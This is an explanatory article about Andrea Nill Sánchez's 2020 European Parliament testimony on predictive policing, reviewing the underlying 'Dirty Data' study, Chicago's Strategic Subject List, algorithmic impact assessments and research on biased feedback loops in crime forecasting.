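# Andrea Nill Sánchez's 2020 testimony to the European Parliament on predictive policing

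## What did Andrea Nill Sánchez tell the European Parliament, and what did she ask for?

On 20 February 2020, Andrea Nill Sánchez testified in Brussels before the European Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). She was then executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. She spoke about predictive policing, which uses software to analyse data and forecast where a crime may occur, or who may commit or suffer one. She argued that this software learns from police records corrupted by unlawful and discriminatory policing, and that it will remain unsafe until the justice system behind those records changes. She also wanted any public agency considering a system to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before using it. Such an assessment reviews the system's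 likely effects and is open to outside scrutiny.

The AI Now Institute announced the testimony the next day in *On the risks and harms of predictive policing* (2020). Every quotation of Nill Sánchez below comes from passages of the testimony reproduced in two press reports, The Next Web's *Predictive policing systems are flawed because they replicate and amplify racism* (2020) and Techdirt's *EU Parliament Told Predictive Policing Software Relies On Dirty Data*.

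### The witness and the hearing

Nill Sánchez had worked in law and communications before she testified. According to *Andrea Nill Sánchez*, a profile by the consultancy Raben, she started out as a Spanish-language spokesperson for a trade union and then reported for ThinkProgress, a news site tied to the Center for American Progress. She covered immigration there, according to Truthout's author page from those years, *Andrea Nill Sanchez*. She earned a law degree at Yale, clerked for a federal judge in New York and worked as a trial attorney at the firm Keker, Van Nest & Peters. At AI Now, she was one of sixteen authors of the institute's yearly survey, the *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019). She later ran communications for Columbia University's Justice Lab and then joined Raben.

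Nill Sánchez presented research to the committee, told members it was her colleagues' work, and added a recommendation. The research, *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019), examined thirteen US jurisdictions with documented police misconduct that had also used or developed predictive policing.

The hearing, "Artificial Intelligence in Criminal Law", was held on a Thursday afternoon and dealt with the technology's use by police and judicial authorities. The European Parliament's advance notice, *MEPs to look into Artificial Intelligence in criminal law on Thursday*, listed speakers from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the Council of Europe and a United Nations crime research institute, along with academics, think tanks and civil society groups. Wahl's *EP LIBE* (2020) reported that discussion centred on facial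 recognition, predictive policing and risk assessment, which scores how likely a person is to reoffend. The day before the hearing, the European Commission had published its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, which proposed adjusting the EU's existing rules.

Nill Sánchez was speaking to legislators who would soon have to write a law. The LIBE committee had 68 members and, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *CAIDP Update*, had long led Parliament's work on data protection and electronic surveillance.

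Other speakers were less hostile to the technology. The keynote from the Council of Europe, a 47-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, covered the dangers of AI but also its uses for investigators, including linking clues across cold cases, tracing the origin of child abuse images and detecting corruption. It touched on predictive policing only briefly. The published text, *LIBE Public Hearing "Artificial Intelligence in Criminal Law"* (2020), cites criticism that PredPol, an American place-based product, had given officers no information they did not already have after almost ten years. That criticism concerns usefulness, whereas Nill Sánchez's complaint was about harm and would stand even if the software forecast police activity very well.

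### What she meant by predictive policing and dirty data

She told the committee that predictive policing is "neither magic nor a precise science". Her definition closely follows the one in her colleagues' study. Richardson and colleagues distinguish two forms. A place-based system ranks locations and time windows by expected crime, and commanders use the ranking to decide where to send patrols. A person-based system scores or lists individuals by their expected involvement in crime, as offender or victim. Chicago's person-based Strategic Subject List, for example, scored people whom the police judged at risk of shooting someone or being shot. Both forms draw mainly on historical police data about past crimes (their type, time and place), arrests, and calls for service.

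"Dirty data" is an older term from data mining for missing entries, wrong entries and the same fact stored in different formats. Richardson and colleagues widened it to include police records produced or distorted by corrupt, biased or unlawful practices. Their examples include arrests of people on whom officers had planted evidence, false reports of crime, and statistics that a department manipulated to win funding or good publicity. The two kinds of dirty data need different remedies. A programmer can find a missing postcode, but the record of an arrest for planted drugs may be complete and correctly formatted, with nothing in the file to show that it is false.

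### The argument, step by step

The published passages and the press summaries around them give an argument in six steps.

1. Police records show what the police do, and crime itself only indirectly. Nill Sánchez called police data "inherently subjective" and said that it reflects "police practices and policies—not actual crime rates". Officers choose where to look, whom to stop and which offences to ignore, and an offence that no one reports or notices leaves no record. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, had made the same point about the software: it appeared to predict policing more accurately than it predicted crime.

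2. Misconduct distorts the records further. Richardson and colleagues describe how this worked in New York, where police commanders were under pressure to show falling crime every year. Some went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, which kept the count of serious crimes low. Meanwhile officers planted drugs or falsified records to meet quotas for arrests and summonses, which kept the count of street enforcement high. The same department's data therefore erred in two directions at once.

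3. A system that learns from such records repeats the distortion. Her main example was Chicago, where, she said, the police department's discriminatory practices produced dirty data that the predictive system "directly ingested". People whom officers had wrongly stopped and arrested ended up on the Strategic Subject List. If police then act on the output, a feedback loop can form, in which predictions direct patrols, patrols produce records, and those records shape the next predictions.

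4. Outsiders can rarely check any of this. The passages in print do not include her own words on secrecy, but Techdirt makes the point in its account of the testimony, and Richardson and colleagues make it in the study: few vendors fully disclose how their systems operate or which data each police force feeds in.

5. The problem is not confined to the United States. She described discriminatory policing as "endemic across the globe, including in Europe".

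6. Predictive policing systems therefore "will never be safe", in her words, until the criminal justice system on which they rest is reformed.

The first step is nearly true by definition, but Nill Sánchez stated the third more firmly than her source did. She told the committee that in nine of the thirteen jurisdictions there was "a high risk" that predictions reflected biased data. Richardson and colleagues wrote of "at least some risk" in the nine and a substantial risk in several situations.

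Her fifth step needed other evidence, since the study covered only American police. Some was available in Williams and Kind's *Data-driven policing*, which had examined discriminatory policing practices across Europe. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, it found that predictive systems were likely to mark areas with many minority residents as "risky". In *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital 'prediction'* (2025), the civil liberties group Statewatch described police in several parts of Europe using such systems despite the partial ban in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

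To get from a serious risk to "never", the argument must also assume that no one can clean the data. The Next Web paraphrased her as saying that no current technical method could resolve the problem. Her colleagues had made a similar argument, writing that one record can be manipulated in several ways at once, which makes it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a system to separate good data from bad. They were answering P. Jeffrey Brantingham, a researcher in the field, who in 2018 had urged police and vendors to find ways to detect and correct bias in the data before anyone rejected it outright. Much of the dispute over her conclusion is about whether such correction is possible.

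### The algorithmic impact assessment

Her request was narrower than her conclusion. She said that agencies considering predictive policing tools should, "as a first step", carry out algorithmic impact assessments with four parts: a self-assessment of the system's effects on fairness, justice and bias; an external review; public notice and comment; and stronger procedures for challenging harmful effects.

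The four parts come almost word for word from an earlier AI Now document, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), which set out five elements for public agencies in general. Nill Sánchez merged two of them, notice and comment, into one. Reisman and colleagues credited the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who had proposed "Algorithmic Impact Statements" for predictive policing. They took the basic design from American environmental law, which requires federal agencies to study a project's effects on the human environment before going ahead.

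Suppose a city police department wants to buy a place-based system that ranks street blocks for each shift. Under the 2018 framework, the department would start by publishing its definition of an "automated decision system", before anyone signs a contract. A careless definition could exclude this product. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, defines profiling as the evaluation of individual people, which software that ranks blocks does not necessarily do. Reisman and colleagues therefore suggest wording that also covers tools for forecasting crime trends and allocating police.

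For the self-assessment, the department would have to write down which records the ranking uses, which years they cover, and what courts or investigators found about its officers' conduct in those years. Reisman and colleagues want the assessment to cover not only the software but also the history of discrimination in the place where it will be used and how officers act on its output. The department would consult people in the neighbourhoods likely to rank highest. It would have to explain why the system will do those neighbourhoods more good than harm and how the department plans to correct errors, with a summary for lay readers.

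The external review follows a plan, also drawn up before the purchase, that lets independent researchers examine the system soon after launch. Reisman and colleagues give six months as an example. Researchers could often manage without the source code, but they would need the inputs, the rankings, and probably the training data to compare how the system treats different parts of the city. Studying one prediction at a time would reveal little. Reisman and colleagues point out that in New York, an explanation of a single "stop and frisk" encounter would not have shown that Black and Latino men made up over 80% of those stopped. Residents could propose researchers they trust, and findings would normally be public. The framework suggests that an independent oversight office could fund the work so that academics and community groups don't have to pay for it.

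Notice and comment means that before the city commits to a system, it tells residents the system's purpose, reach, rules of use and timetable. It also publishes the self-assessment and the access plan, and takes objections. The city must do this even if the software is free. The data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After a journalist exposed the partnership in 2018, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. Early disclosure also gives the city some bargaining power over trade secrets, because it can still reject a vendor that refuses outside testing.

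The last part would let residents challenge the department if it hid the system, accepted sweeping secrecy claims from the vendor or overlooked an obvious harm. They could complain to an oversight body and, if that failed, go to court. Reisman and colleagues intended such a challenge to be able to stop an agency from using a system. They also wanted agencies to repeat the whole assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, which was not among the four parts Nill Sánchez listed.

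EU law already included a weaker version of this procedure. The GDPR requires organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data (a separate directive governs the police), but, as Reisman and colleagues observe, those assessments are not made public and include no built-in review by outside researchers. Nill Sánchez's proposal would therefore mainly have added public disclosure and a right of challenge.

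### Did she ask for a ban?

In the published passages, Nill Sánchez says that reform must come first and proposes the assessment. She does not ask Parliament in them to prohibit predictive policing or to tell police forces already using it to stop.

Her institute, AI Now, had already called for a ban on one use of AI. Crawford and colleagues, including Nill Sánchez, published the *AI Now 2019 Report* on 12 December 2019, ten weeks before the hearing. The first of the institute's twelve recommendations called for regulators to ban affect recognition, software that claims to read emotion or personality from a face, in important decisions about people's lives. The second called for governments and businesses to halt facial recognition in sensitive settings, including policing, until researchers had fully studied the risks and adequate regulations were in place. None of the twelve mentions predictive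 policing by name. They do include impact assessments, as a way to decide "whether and how" to use an AI system.

The institute said in its notice *Researchers criticize AI software that predicts emotions* that it put affect recognition first because science did not justify the technology and there was still time to prevent its wide adoption. The second reason hardly applied to predictive policing, which American police departments had been using for years. That may explain why the request on predictive policing was milder, though this explanation doesn't appear in the recommendations or the published testimony.

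Readers at the time drew different conclusions from her words. Techdirt took the assessment as a bare minimum and reform "from the ground up" as the real demand. Criminal Legal News, in *Problems With Predictive Policing*, presented the four parts as minimum conditions for using the software and left out the demand for reform altogether, which made her sound a good deal more accommodating. (The article also refers to her as "he".)

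Both readings have some support, because the two halves of her message are in tension. If no predictive policing system can be safe before the justice system is reformed, every honest assessment before then should end in refusal, and a city could fairly ask why it should do one. Taken literally, her condition is more demanding than the halt on facial recognition, which study and legislation could end within a few years. Reforming the American criminal justice system, which she described as a vestige of slavery and centuries of racism, would take much longer.

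The most plausible way to reconcile the two halves is to treat the assessment as a means of refusing the software. Reisman and colleagues wrote that it should help communities decide "where – or if" a system is acceptable, and they thought a proper review in New Orleans might have led the city to reject the software. Richardson and colleagues also wanted the public to be able to "know, assess, and reject" predictive policing. On this view, Nill Sánchez expected most assessments to go against the software and wanted an informed public in each city to refuse it. Where the software is already running, an assessment also forces the department to disclose what it has. Even requiring assessments would have been a change. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh said that regulators weigh a drug's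 harms and benefits before it goes on sale, but that generally no one does the same for police technology before it is used.

But her first step could work against her own position, because the procedure could approve the software as well as reject it. The department that wants the software writes the self-assessment, even though its own records are in doubt. Reisman and colleagues admitted that without oversight, agencies could treat an assessment as a formality. They cited an environmental review of a highway project in Corpus Christi, Texas, which missed that the road would further isolate a historically Black neighbourhood. Residents later won a settlement worth millions of dollars. *Assembling Accountability* (2023), a study by the research institute Data & Society, identifies the general problem that the impacts assessors measure can fail to capture the harm people suffer. For example,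 a police force could report that its rankings were accurate to the block without reporting how extra patrols affect the people who live there. Such assessments were nevertheless catching on in both government and business within about a year of the hearing, as Moss, Metcalf and colleagues noted in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021).

The published passages give no test for when a justice system counts as reformed, which leaves a gap in her condition. The nearest thing in American practice is the consent decree, a court-supervised agreement that binds a police department to specified changes. Richardson and colleagues found that such interventions concentrate on officers' conduct and pay little or no attention to the data left over from the years of misconduct. A department could satisfy every term of its decree and still train new software on old arrest records.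 Even by her reasoning, then, reform alone would not make the software safe. A city would still need something like her assessment afterwards to establish which years of records to discard.

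## What did the study behind the testimony find?

Richardson and colleagues chose thirteen jurisdictions where official findings of police misconduct overlapped in time with the development or use of predictive policing: Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Ferguson, Miami, Milwaukee, New Orleans, New York, Newark, Philadelphia, Seattle, Maricopa County in Arizona and Suffolk County in New York. They relied on investigations, court rulings and settlements for evidence of the misconduct, and gathered information about the software from whatever was public, including vendors' blogs, marketing material, local government records and news reports.

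Richardson and colleagues then checked whether predictive systems had access to data from the periods of unlawful or biased policing. In Seattle, for example, the US Justice Department's findings covered 2009 to 2011, and police documents showed that the city's PredPol system used crime data going back to 2008. They concluded that data from such periods had been available to a predictive system in nine of the thirteen jurisdictions. They could not tell from the public documents whether this was also true of the other four.

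This method treats everything a department recorded during a period of misconduct as suspect, which is more reasonable in some places than in others. In New York, a federal court found that officers had made unconstitutional and racially biased stops, and a biased stop can lead directly to a biased record. In Miami, the finding was a pattern of excessive force with firearms, which is serious but doesn't obviously distort records of where burglaries happened. Richardson and colleagues did not audit any police records or test any software, so they could not say how far off any city's predictions were. They used three case studies to connect bad records with actual systems, and the Chicago study is by far the fullest.

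### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2015 the ACLU's Illinois branch reported that many street stops by Chicago police were unlawful and that the stops fell disproportionately on Black residents. The report used police records from 2012 to 2014. Later in 2015, the city released a video of an officer fatally shooting Laquan McDonald, a Black 17-year-old. The protests that followed led to a federal investigation. The Justice Department reviewed records from 2011 to 2016 and found a pattern of unconstitutional force. It also found that officers had written false or inaccurate reports, some of which led to false arrests and convictions.

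The police used the Strategic Subject List during the same years. The Illinois Institute of Technology built it, and the police received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The list went through five versions from 2012 until the Crime and Victimization Risk Model replaced it in January 2019. The models did not distinguish likely victims from likely offenders.

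The fifth version used eight variables. Two counted how often the person had been the victim of a shooting and of an aggravated battery or assault. The others were age at latest arrest, arrests for violent offences, arrests for unlawful use of a weapon, narcotics arrests, gang affiliation, and the trend in the person's recent involvement in crime. Most of these came from arrest records, and none required a conviction, so an arrest still counted if prosecutors dropped the charge or a jury acquitted the person.

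The police kept the formula secret. In 2017, after a legal fight with the *Chicago Sun-Times*, they released the scores and inputs of 398,684 people, without names, and outsiders used the data to estimate how the formula worked. *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (The New York Times, 2017) used a linear regression to estimate how much each input mattered. On a scale from 0 to 500, the score fell by about 40 points for every decade of age. Being the victim of a shooting or an assault mattered far more than an arrest for weapons or domestic violence, and gang affiliation made almost no difference. *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017), an analysis for the research group Upturn, attributed about 89% of the variation in scores to age alone.

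If that is right, a false weapons charge would usually have raised a person's score only slightly. A false arrest had a greater effect by giving the person a score in the first place.

Richardson and colleagues took their most striking figures from this release. They wrote that more than a third of the people in it had no history of arrest or of being a victim of crime, and that almost 70% of that group had a high risk score. The first figure is slightly too high. In Posadas's count, which they cite, 133,474 people (just over a third) had no arrest, but 126,904 (32%) had neither an arrest nor a record as a victim. Of that smaller group, 88,592 people (almost 70%) scored above 250, the level at which the police said that individuals came to their attention. But the threshold was so low that 72% of everyone in the data scored above it, so people with apparently clean records were no more likely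 than the rest to rank as high risk.

The claim that a third of those listed had never been arrested is probably false. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that everyone with a score had at least one arrest in the four years before it was calculated. Shooting victims with no arrest got no score, because the police gave identification numbers to arrestees but not to victims. The official description of the dataset, *Strategic Subject List*, also calls it a listing of arrest data, from August 2012 to July 2016. The claim most likely arose because the released columns covered only certain kinds of arrest, so someone whose only arrest was for a driving offence appeared to have none. However, an arrest for something minor and non-violent was enough to produce a score.

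The study's third figure is that 56% of Black men under thirty in Chicago had a score. Chicago magazine calculated this in 2017 for men aged 20 to 29, counting any score, high or low. Because people got a score by being arrested recently, the figure is roughly the share of young Black men in the city whom the police had arrested within four years. It is better evidence for the study's argument than the figures about people with no arrests. The model did not use race, yet the inspector general noted that the people it scored had the same demographic make-up as the people the police arrested. According to the Justice Department, the police department that made those arrests engaged in unconstitutional conduct that fell disproportionately on Black and Latino residents.

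Nill Sánchez therefore had good grounds for telling the committee that Chicago's system took in dirty data directly. Her claim that it put wrongly arrested people on the list is also very likely true, because false arrests were documented and the model scored every recent arrestee. However, Richardson and colleagues did not identify or count such people.

### What happened to the people on the list

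The best evidence on the list's effects concerns its first version, which was much simpler. That version counted how many of the people arrested with someone later died by homicide, and how many of the people arrested with those people did. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, in *Predictions put into practice*. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list and left district commanders to decide how to respond. The police would not assign people to the list at random, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 others with at least one such link to a homicide victim. They weighted this group to match the listed people on age, race, arrest history and, as closely as they could, risk score.

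Over the following year, people on the list were no less likely than the matched comparison group to be victims of a shooting or homicide. They were 50% more likely to have at least one contact card, the form officers fill in after a street stop. There was no statistically significant difference in arrests overall, but people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, which was a significant difference. That result is based on small numbers, with nine people arrested from the list and five from the comparison group.

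Richardson and colleagues summarise these findings in two ways that seem to conflict. In one passage, being on the list had a direct effect on arrests; in another, the extra police contact had no direct effect on arrest. The original evaluation clears this up. Being on the list was associated with more arrests for shootings but not with more arrests overall, and the extra contact did not explain the increase. The police said instead that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues thought this might have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators, but that depends on whether the nine people were guilty, which an arrest does not prove.

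The study also mistakenly calls this evaluation the only known validation of the list. Saunders and colleagues said they were testing what happened when police used the model's predictions, not the model's validity. The Chicago Police Department made the same point in its reply, *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). It added that the first version was long out of date and that the fifth was more than three times as accurate. But the inspector general later found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five.

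Some independent evidence suggests that the later scores had predictive value. The New York Times found that over a third of the people with the maximum score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016. The scores used data up to July of that year, and being shot raised a person's score, so some of those shootings may have contributed to the high scores. The reporters judged this effect to be small.

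Even with a more accurate score, police would still have had to decide how to use it. They described the list largely as a way to warn people and offer them help. According to figures in Chicago magazine, they attempted 1,024 such contacts in 2016 and completed 558, and 26 people came to a meeting where social workers and others offered support. In four gang raids over six months of the same year, police arrested 280 people who had scores. A police order also called for the highest possible charges against anyone who was arrested after receiving a warning visit. Miles Wernick, who led the team that built the model, told the magazine that nobody should use it to arrest or harass people.

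### The end of the programme

The police told the inspector general in August 2019 that they intended to stop using the risk models, and they stopped on 1 November. The inspector general's review was published on 23 January 2020, four weeks before the hearing in Brussels. Nill Sánchez's published remarks describe the Chicago system in the past tense but do not mention that it had been shut down.

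It is unclear whether critics brought about the program's closure. The federal grant had ended on 30 September, and in January 2019 the police still had no plan for running the model without it. By August they had not even obtained the algorithm from the Illinois Institute of Technology.

The review still found serious problems. Posadas had reported in 2017 that the scores changed every day, but according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General they did not change between August 2016 and January 2019. A small share of the records had errors, including criminal activity dated after the person's death. One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police's own data listed 16.3% as confirmed members. Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and the sheriff's office, the mayor's office and prosecutors also received them.

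The inspector general shared the study's concern about arrests. The models treated people as having committed the offences they were arrested for, so the police may in effect have punished some for acts that no court had found they committed. The inspector general recommended cleaning the data and treating arrests that led to a conviction differently from those that did not. This would help people whose cases collapsed, but not those convicted on an officer's false report. The Justice Department had found such cases in Chicago.

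### New Orleans and Maricopa County

The evidence from New Orleans is less direct. The Justice Department reported in 2011 that the city's police had made unlawful stops and arrests, used excessive force and failed to prevent discriminatory policing. It also found racial disparities in youth arrests too large to be explained by differences in offending alone. The city began using Palantir's software in 2012. Presentations by city officials show that the software drew on police reports, calls for service and the cards on which officers record encounters with residents. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had corrected these records first.

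Richardson and colleagues also point to the system's output. City documents described the victims and perpetrators it identified in violent or gang crime as overwhelmingly young, Black and male, the group that police had disproportionately targeted. The researchers concede that there could be other explanations, and this evidence is weak because a murder victim enters police records whether or not officers patrol the area fairly. Their stronger evidence is that the software used field cards and police reports from a department whose stops and arrests were unlawful on a large scale.

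Maricopa County is an even weaker example of contaminated software, although the misconduct is beyond doubt. A federal court ruled in 2013 that the sheriff's office had unconstitutionally stopped and detained Latino drivers, and in 2016 it held several officers in contempt for defying its order. But Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that the sheriff's office had a predictive system. They looked instead at Glendale, Mesa, Peoria and Tempe, four cities in the county that had used or piloted one and shared data or police resources with the sheriff.

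Mesa comes closest to showing a link between the sheriff's records and a predictive system. Its police used AZ Link, a regional data-sharing platform that held those records, and in 2016 they signed a contract with PredPol that required them to supply crime data. It is unknown whether that data included the sheriff's records. Glendale's pilot took place in 2012, four years before its police formally began sharing data with the sheriff through AZ Link. Richardson and colleagues conclude that there is "no current evidence of dirty data in any of these systems", which follows from what they found. Elsewhere in the article, they forecast an "extremely high risk" that any predictive system in the county will end up using such data.

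### From "some risk" to "high risk"

Nill Sánchez spoke of a high risk in all nine jurisdictions, while her colleagues had written of "at least some risk". The study supports her claim of a high risk for only some of the nine, such as Chicago and New Orleans.

It is unclear which nine Richardson and colleagues meant. They count Maricopa County among them in their introduction, but in their appendix they mark the evidence as unclear in exactly four places (Baltimore, Ferguson, Milwaukee and Maricopa County), which would put Maricopa among the unresolved cases instead. If the introduction is correct, Nill Sánchez's "high risk" covered a county where her colleagues had found no dirty data in any system.

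She also said that all thirteen jurisdictions had built or acquired predictive systems after their misconduct. To be included in the study, a jurisdiction needed only to have developed or used a system in a period that overlapped with the misconduct findings, and the evidence for some of them is weak. For Milwaukee, the appendix cites a former police chief's expressed interest and federal money the county received for data-driven policing. A year before the hearing, The Next Web (2019) had already overstated the findings by reporting that nine jurisdictions were "probably using dirty data", although the study found only that such data had been available to them.

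Showing that tainted police records were available is only the first step in proving that they affected a system's predictions. A department may hold ten years of records but give a vendor only the latest three. The vendor may then leave out drug arrests and traffic citations, as PredPol said it did. Even if tainted records are included, their effect depends on how many there are and how much weight the model gives them, as Chicago's age-driven scores illustrate. To trace a bad prediction to bad records, a researcher needs the training data, the model and its output.

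Richardson and colleagues blame secrecy for their inability to do this, and their cases support that explanation. In New Orleans, some of what outsiders learned about Palantir's system came from hearings for Kentrell Hickerson, who sought a new trial after his conviction because prosecutors had not disclosed the system's analysis of him. In Chicago, a newspaper had to take legal action to obtain the scores, and their release allowed outsiders to check the claims of the police and of their critics. Still, a vendor may stay silent whether its data is clean or dirty, so its silence doesn't justify changing "some risk" to "high risk", though it is a good reason to make the agency show what it used before anyone relies on the system.

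Richardson and colleagues included only jurisdictions with official findings of misconduct, so the figure of nine in thirteen is not an estimate for American police forces in general. It also does not show that forces without such findings have better records, since many may never have been investigated. In November 2018, US attorney general Jeff Sessions made new consent decrees harder to obtain, which could leave more misconduct undocumented.

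None of the police reform agreements that Richardson and colleagues reviewed restricted the use of records from years of police misconduct. The researchers also found few, if any, efforts by departments or vendors to assess or reduce the problem of using those records. A European force could make the same mistake, but the American cases do not show how many have. Finding out would require repeating the study in each country, with evidence about each force's conduct and the records its software uses.

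## Must biased police records produce biased predictions?

Nill Sánchez's conclusion that predictive policing "will never be safe" without wider reform depends on her claim that no current technical method can repair the records. The term "dirty data" covers several faults. Some records are false, such as those of arrests for planted drugs. Others are true but reflect unequal enforcement, because officers find more crime in the districts where they search harder. The records also miss more crime in places where victims call the police less often. To repair the records, someone would need to know which reports were false, where officers had patrolled and how many victims had not called the police.

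None of this information enters the published algorithm behind PredPol, the place-based product. The algorithm adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks and calculates the expected rate of crime in each small square of a map:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, the tᵢ are the times of past recorded crimes, θ is the average number of further crimes each one sets off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. The formula does not include race or how the police learned of a crime. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a simple explanation that the borrowed model causes trouble because seismographs pick up an earthquake wherever it happens, and nothing comparable exists for crime.

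### The feedback loop as an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback loop as an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory. Suppose a police station has one patrol and two districts, red and black. Past records show more crime in the red district, so the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black. Each day the station draws a ball, sends the patrol to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officers discover a crime, the station adds another ball of the same colour.

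If a visit to either district has a 10% chance of turning up a crime, the chance of adding a red ball on the first day is 0.6 × 0.10, or 6%, and the chance of adding a black one is 4%. New balls therefore arrive in the same 60:40 ratio as the old ones. The red district's expected share stays at 60%, and the police never learn that the two districts have equal crime. In any single run, early luck moves the share up or down before it settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 60 and 40 balls, the final share will usually lie between 50% and 70%, but with 6 and 4 it could easily be 45% or 75%.

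If the black district's discovery rate rises to 11%, its share tends towards 100%, although it started behind and its rate is only a tenth higher. The shift can be very slow. On the average path from 60:40, with one patrol a day, the black district would need roughly 180 years just to catch up. Loops can run much faster where police log more crimes and the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with drug-crime figures from the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to one of them, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn moved towards sending all patrols there.

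Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because those records come in regardless of where police patrol. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the model's equations give the first Oakland area a share of about 60%, close to the correct figure. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

### A correction and its limits

As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose discounting discoveries from heavily patrolled places. After the officers discover a crime, the station draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two draws differ in colour. If the urn is 60% red and 40% black and both districts have a crime rate of 10%, the chance of adding a red ball is 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.4, and the chance of adding a black one is 0.4 × 0.10 × 0.6. These are equal, so the urn drifts towards an even split. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, it settles at about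 48% and 52%. The rule discards 90% of the discoveries from a district that gets 90% of the patrols, much as survey statisticians give less weight to groups they have sampled too heavily. The police can filter the records before the software receives them, so they don't need the vendor's code.

In simulations, the correction brought both the urn and PredPol's algorithm close to the right shares, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy. The correction also reduces the influence of old records, because the original 60:40 imbalance fades as new balls accumulate. This counts against the idea that corrupt records must distort predictions indefinitely.

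However, the correction accounts only for the number of patrols. If both districts have equal crime but officers search twice as many people per visit in the red one, and so discover twice as much crime there, the corrected urn will settle at two-thirds red. The filter also doesn't remove false records, because it discards an arrest for planted drugs no more often than a genuine one from the same district. Nor does it correct for unequal reporting, since it does not apply to crimes that residents report. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discovered and reported incidents do not track true crime. The correction therefore works best where officers already behave the same way in every district and record what they find honestly, which is a large part of what Nill Sánchez meant by reform.

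### Oakland's drug records

The Oakland figures came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, published in the magazine *Significance* in 2016. Lum worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit research organisation. She and Isaac chose drug crime because it can be measured through public health surveys, without relying on the police. They combined a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population of Oakland to estimate where drug users lived. They then fed police records of drug crime from 2010 and 2011 into PredPol's published algorithm.

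Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but according to The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, the predictions would have sent police to Black neighbourhoods at roughly twice the rate of white ones. In figures that Ensign and colleagues took from the same data, the area with the most police records had 609 incidents and a randomly chosen area had 7, yet estimated daily drug use was only about one and a half times as high in the first area as in the second.

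The study's use of home addresses is a weak point, because people also buy and take drugs elsewhere. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes. She added that the feedback result did not depend on the drug-use estimates. When the simulated police found extra crime in the places they targeted, the algorithm increasingly sent them back, and would do so even if the original records were representative.

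PredPol's main objection was that it did not forecast drug crime or use arrest data. HunchLab, a rival product, also left out drug offences and prostitution because records of these offences depend heavily on whom the police choose to target. Both concentrated on crimes such as burglary and robbery, which the police usually learn about from the public. Victims and witnesses make around 80% of all crime reports, and police on the scene make about 6%, according to figures cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

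This reply is sound but limited. The Oakland simulation shows what the algorithm does with drug records, not that burglary forecasts will go wrong in the same way. But whether the reply applies depends on which offences a department chooses to include. Lum and Isaac pointed out in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* that police in Kent, England, had used PredPol for nuisance crimes, where officers have wide discretion. They also noted that teams led by a PredPol co-founder and by HunchLab's lead data scientist had won prizes in a US government contest that included forecasting vice crime.

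### When victims do not call

Relying on victims' reports avoids much of the problem of unequal enforcement, but victims in some areas are less likely to report crimes than victims in others. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested how this affects predictions, using a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia. The share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 cells, each one square kilometre, with the highest predicted crime.

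In Usaquén, which had the highest rate of victimisation and the lowest rate of reporting, the model found only about a fifth as many hot spots as there really were. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it predicted about a quarter too many. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a cell in Kennedy before the model would flag it. A simple moving average of past crimes gave similar results, so the fault was in the data rather than PredPol's mathematics. The simulation included no feedback and no police misconduct.

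Akpinar and colleagues then tried to correct the predictions by dividing each one by its district's reporting rate. That brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth but often put them in the wrong cells, because reporting also varies within a district. A full correction would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. The US crime victimisation survey covers around 95,000 households but provides reporting rates only nationally and for urban, suburban and rural areas as a whole.

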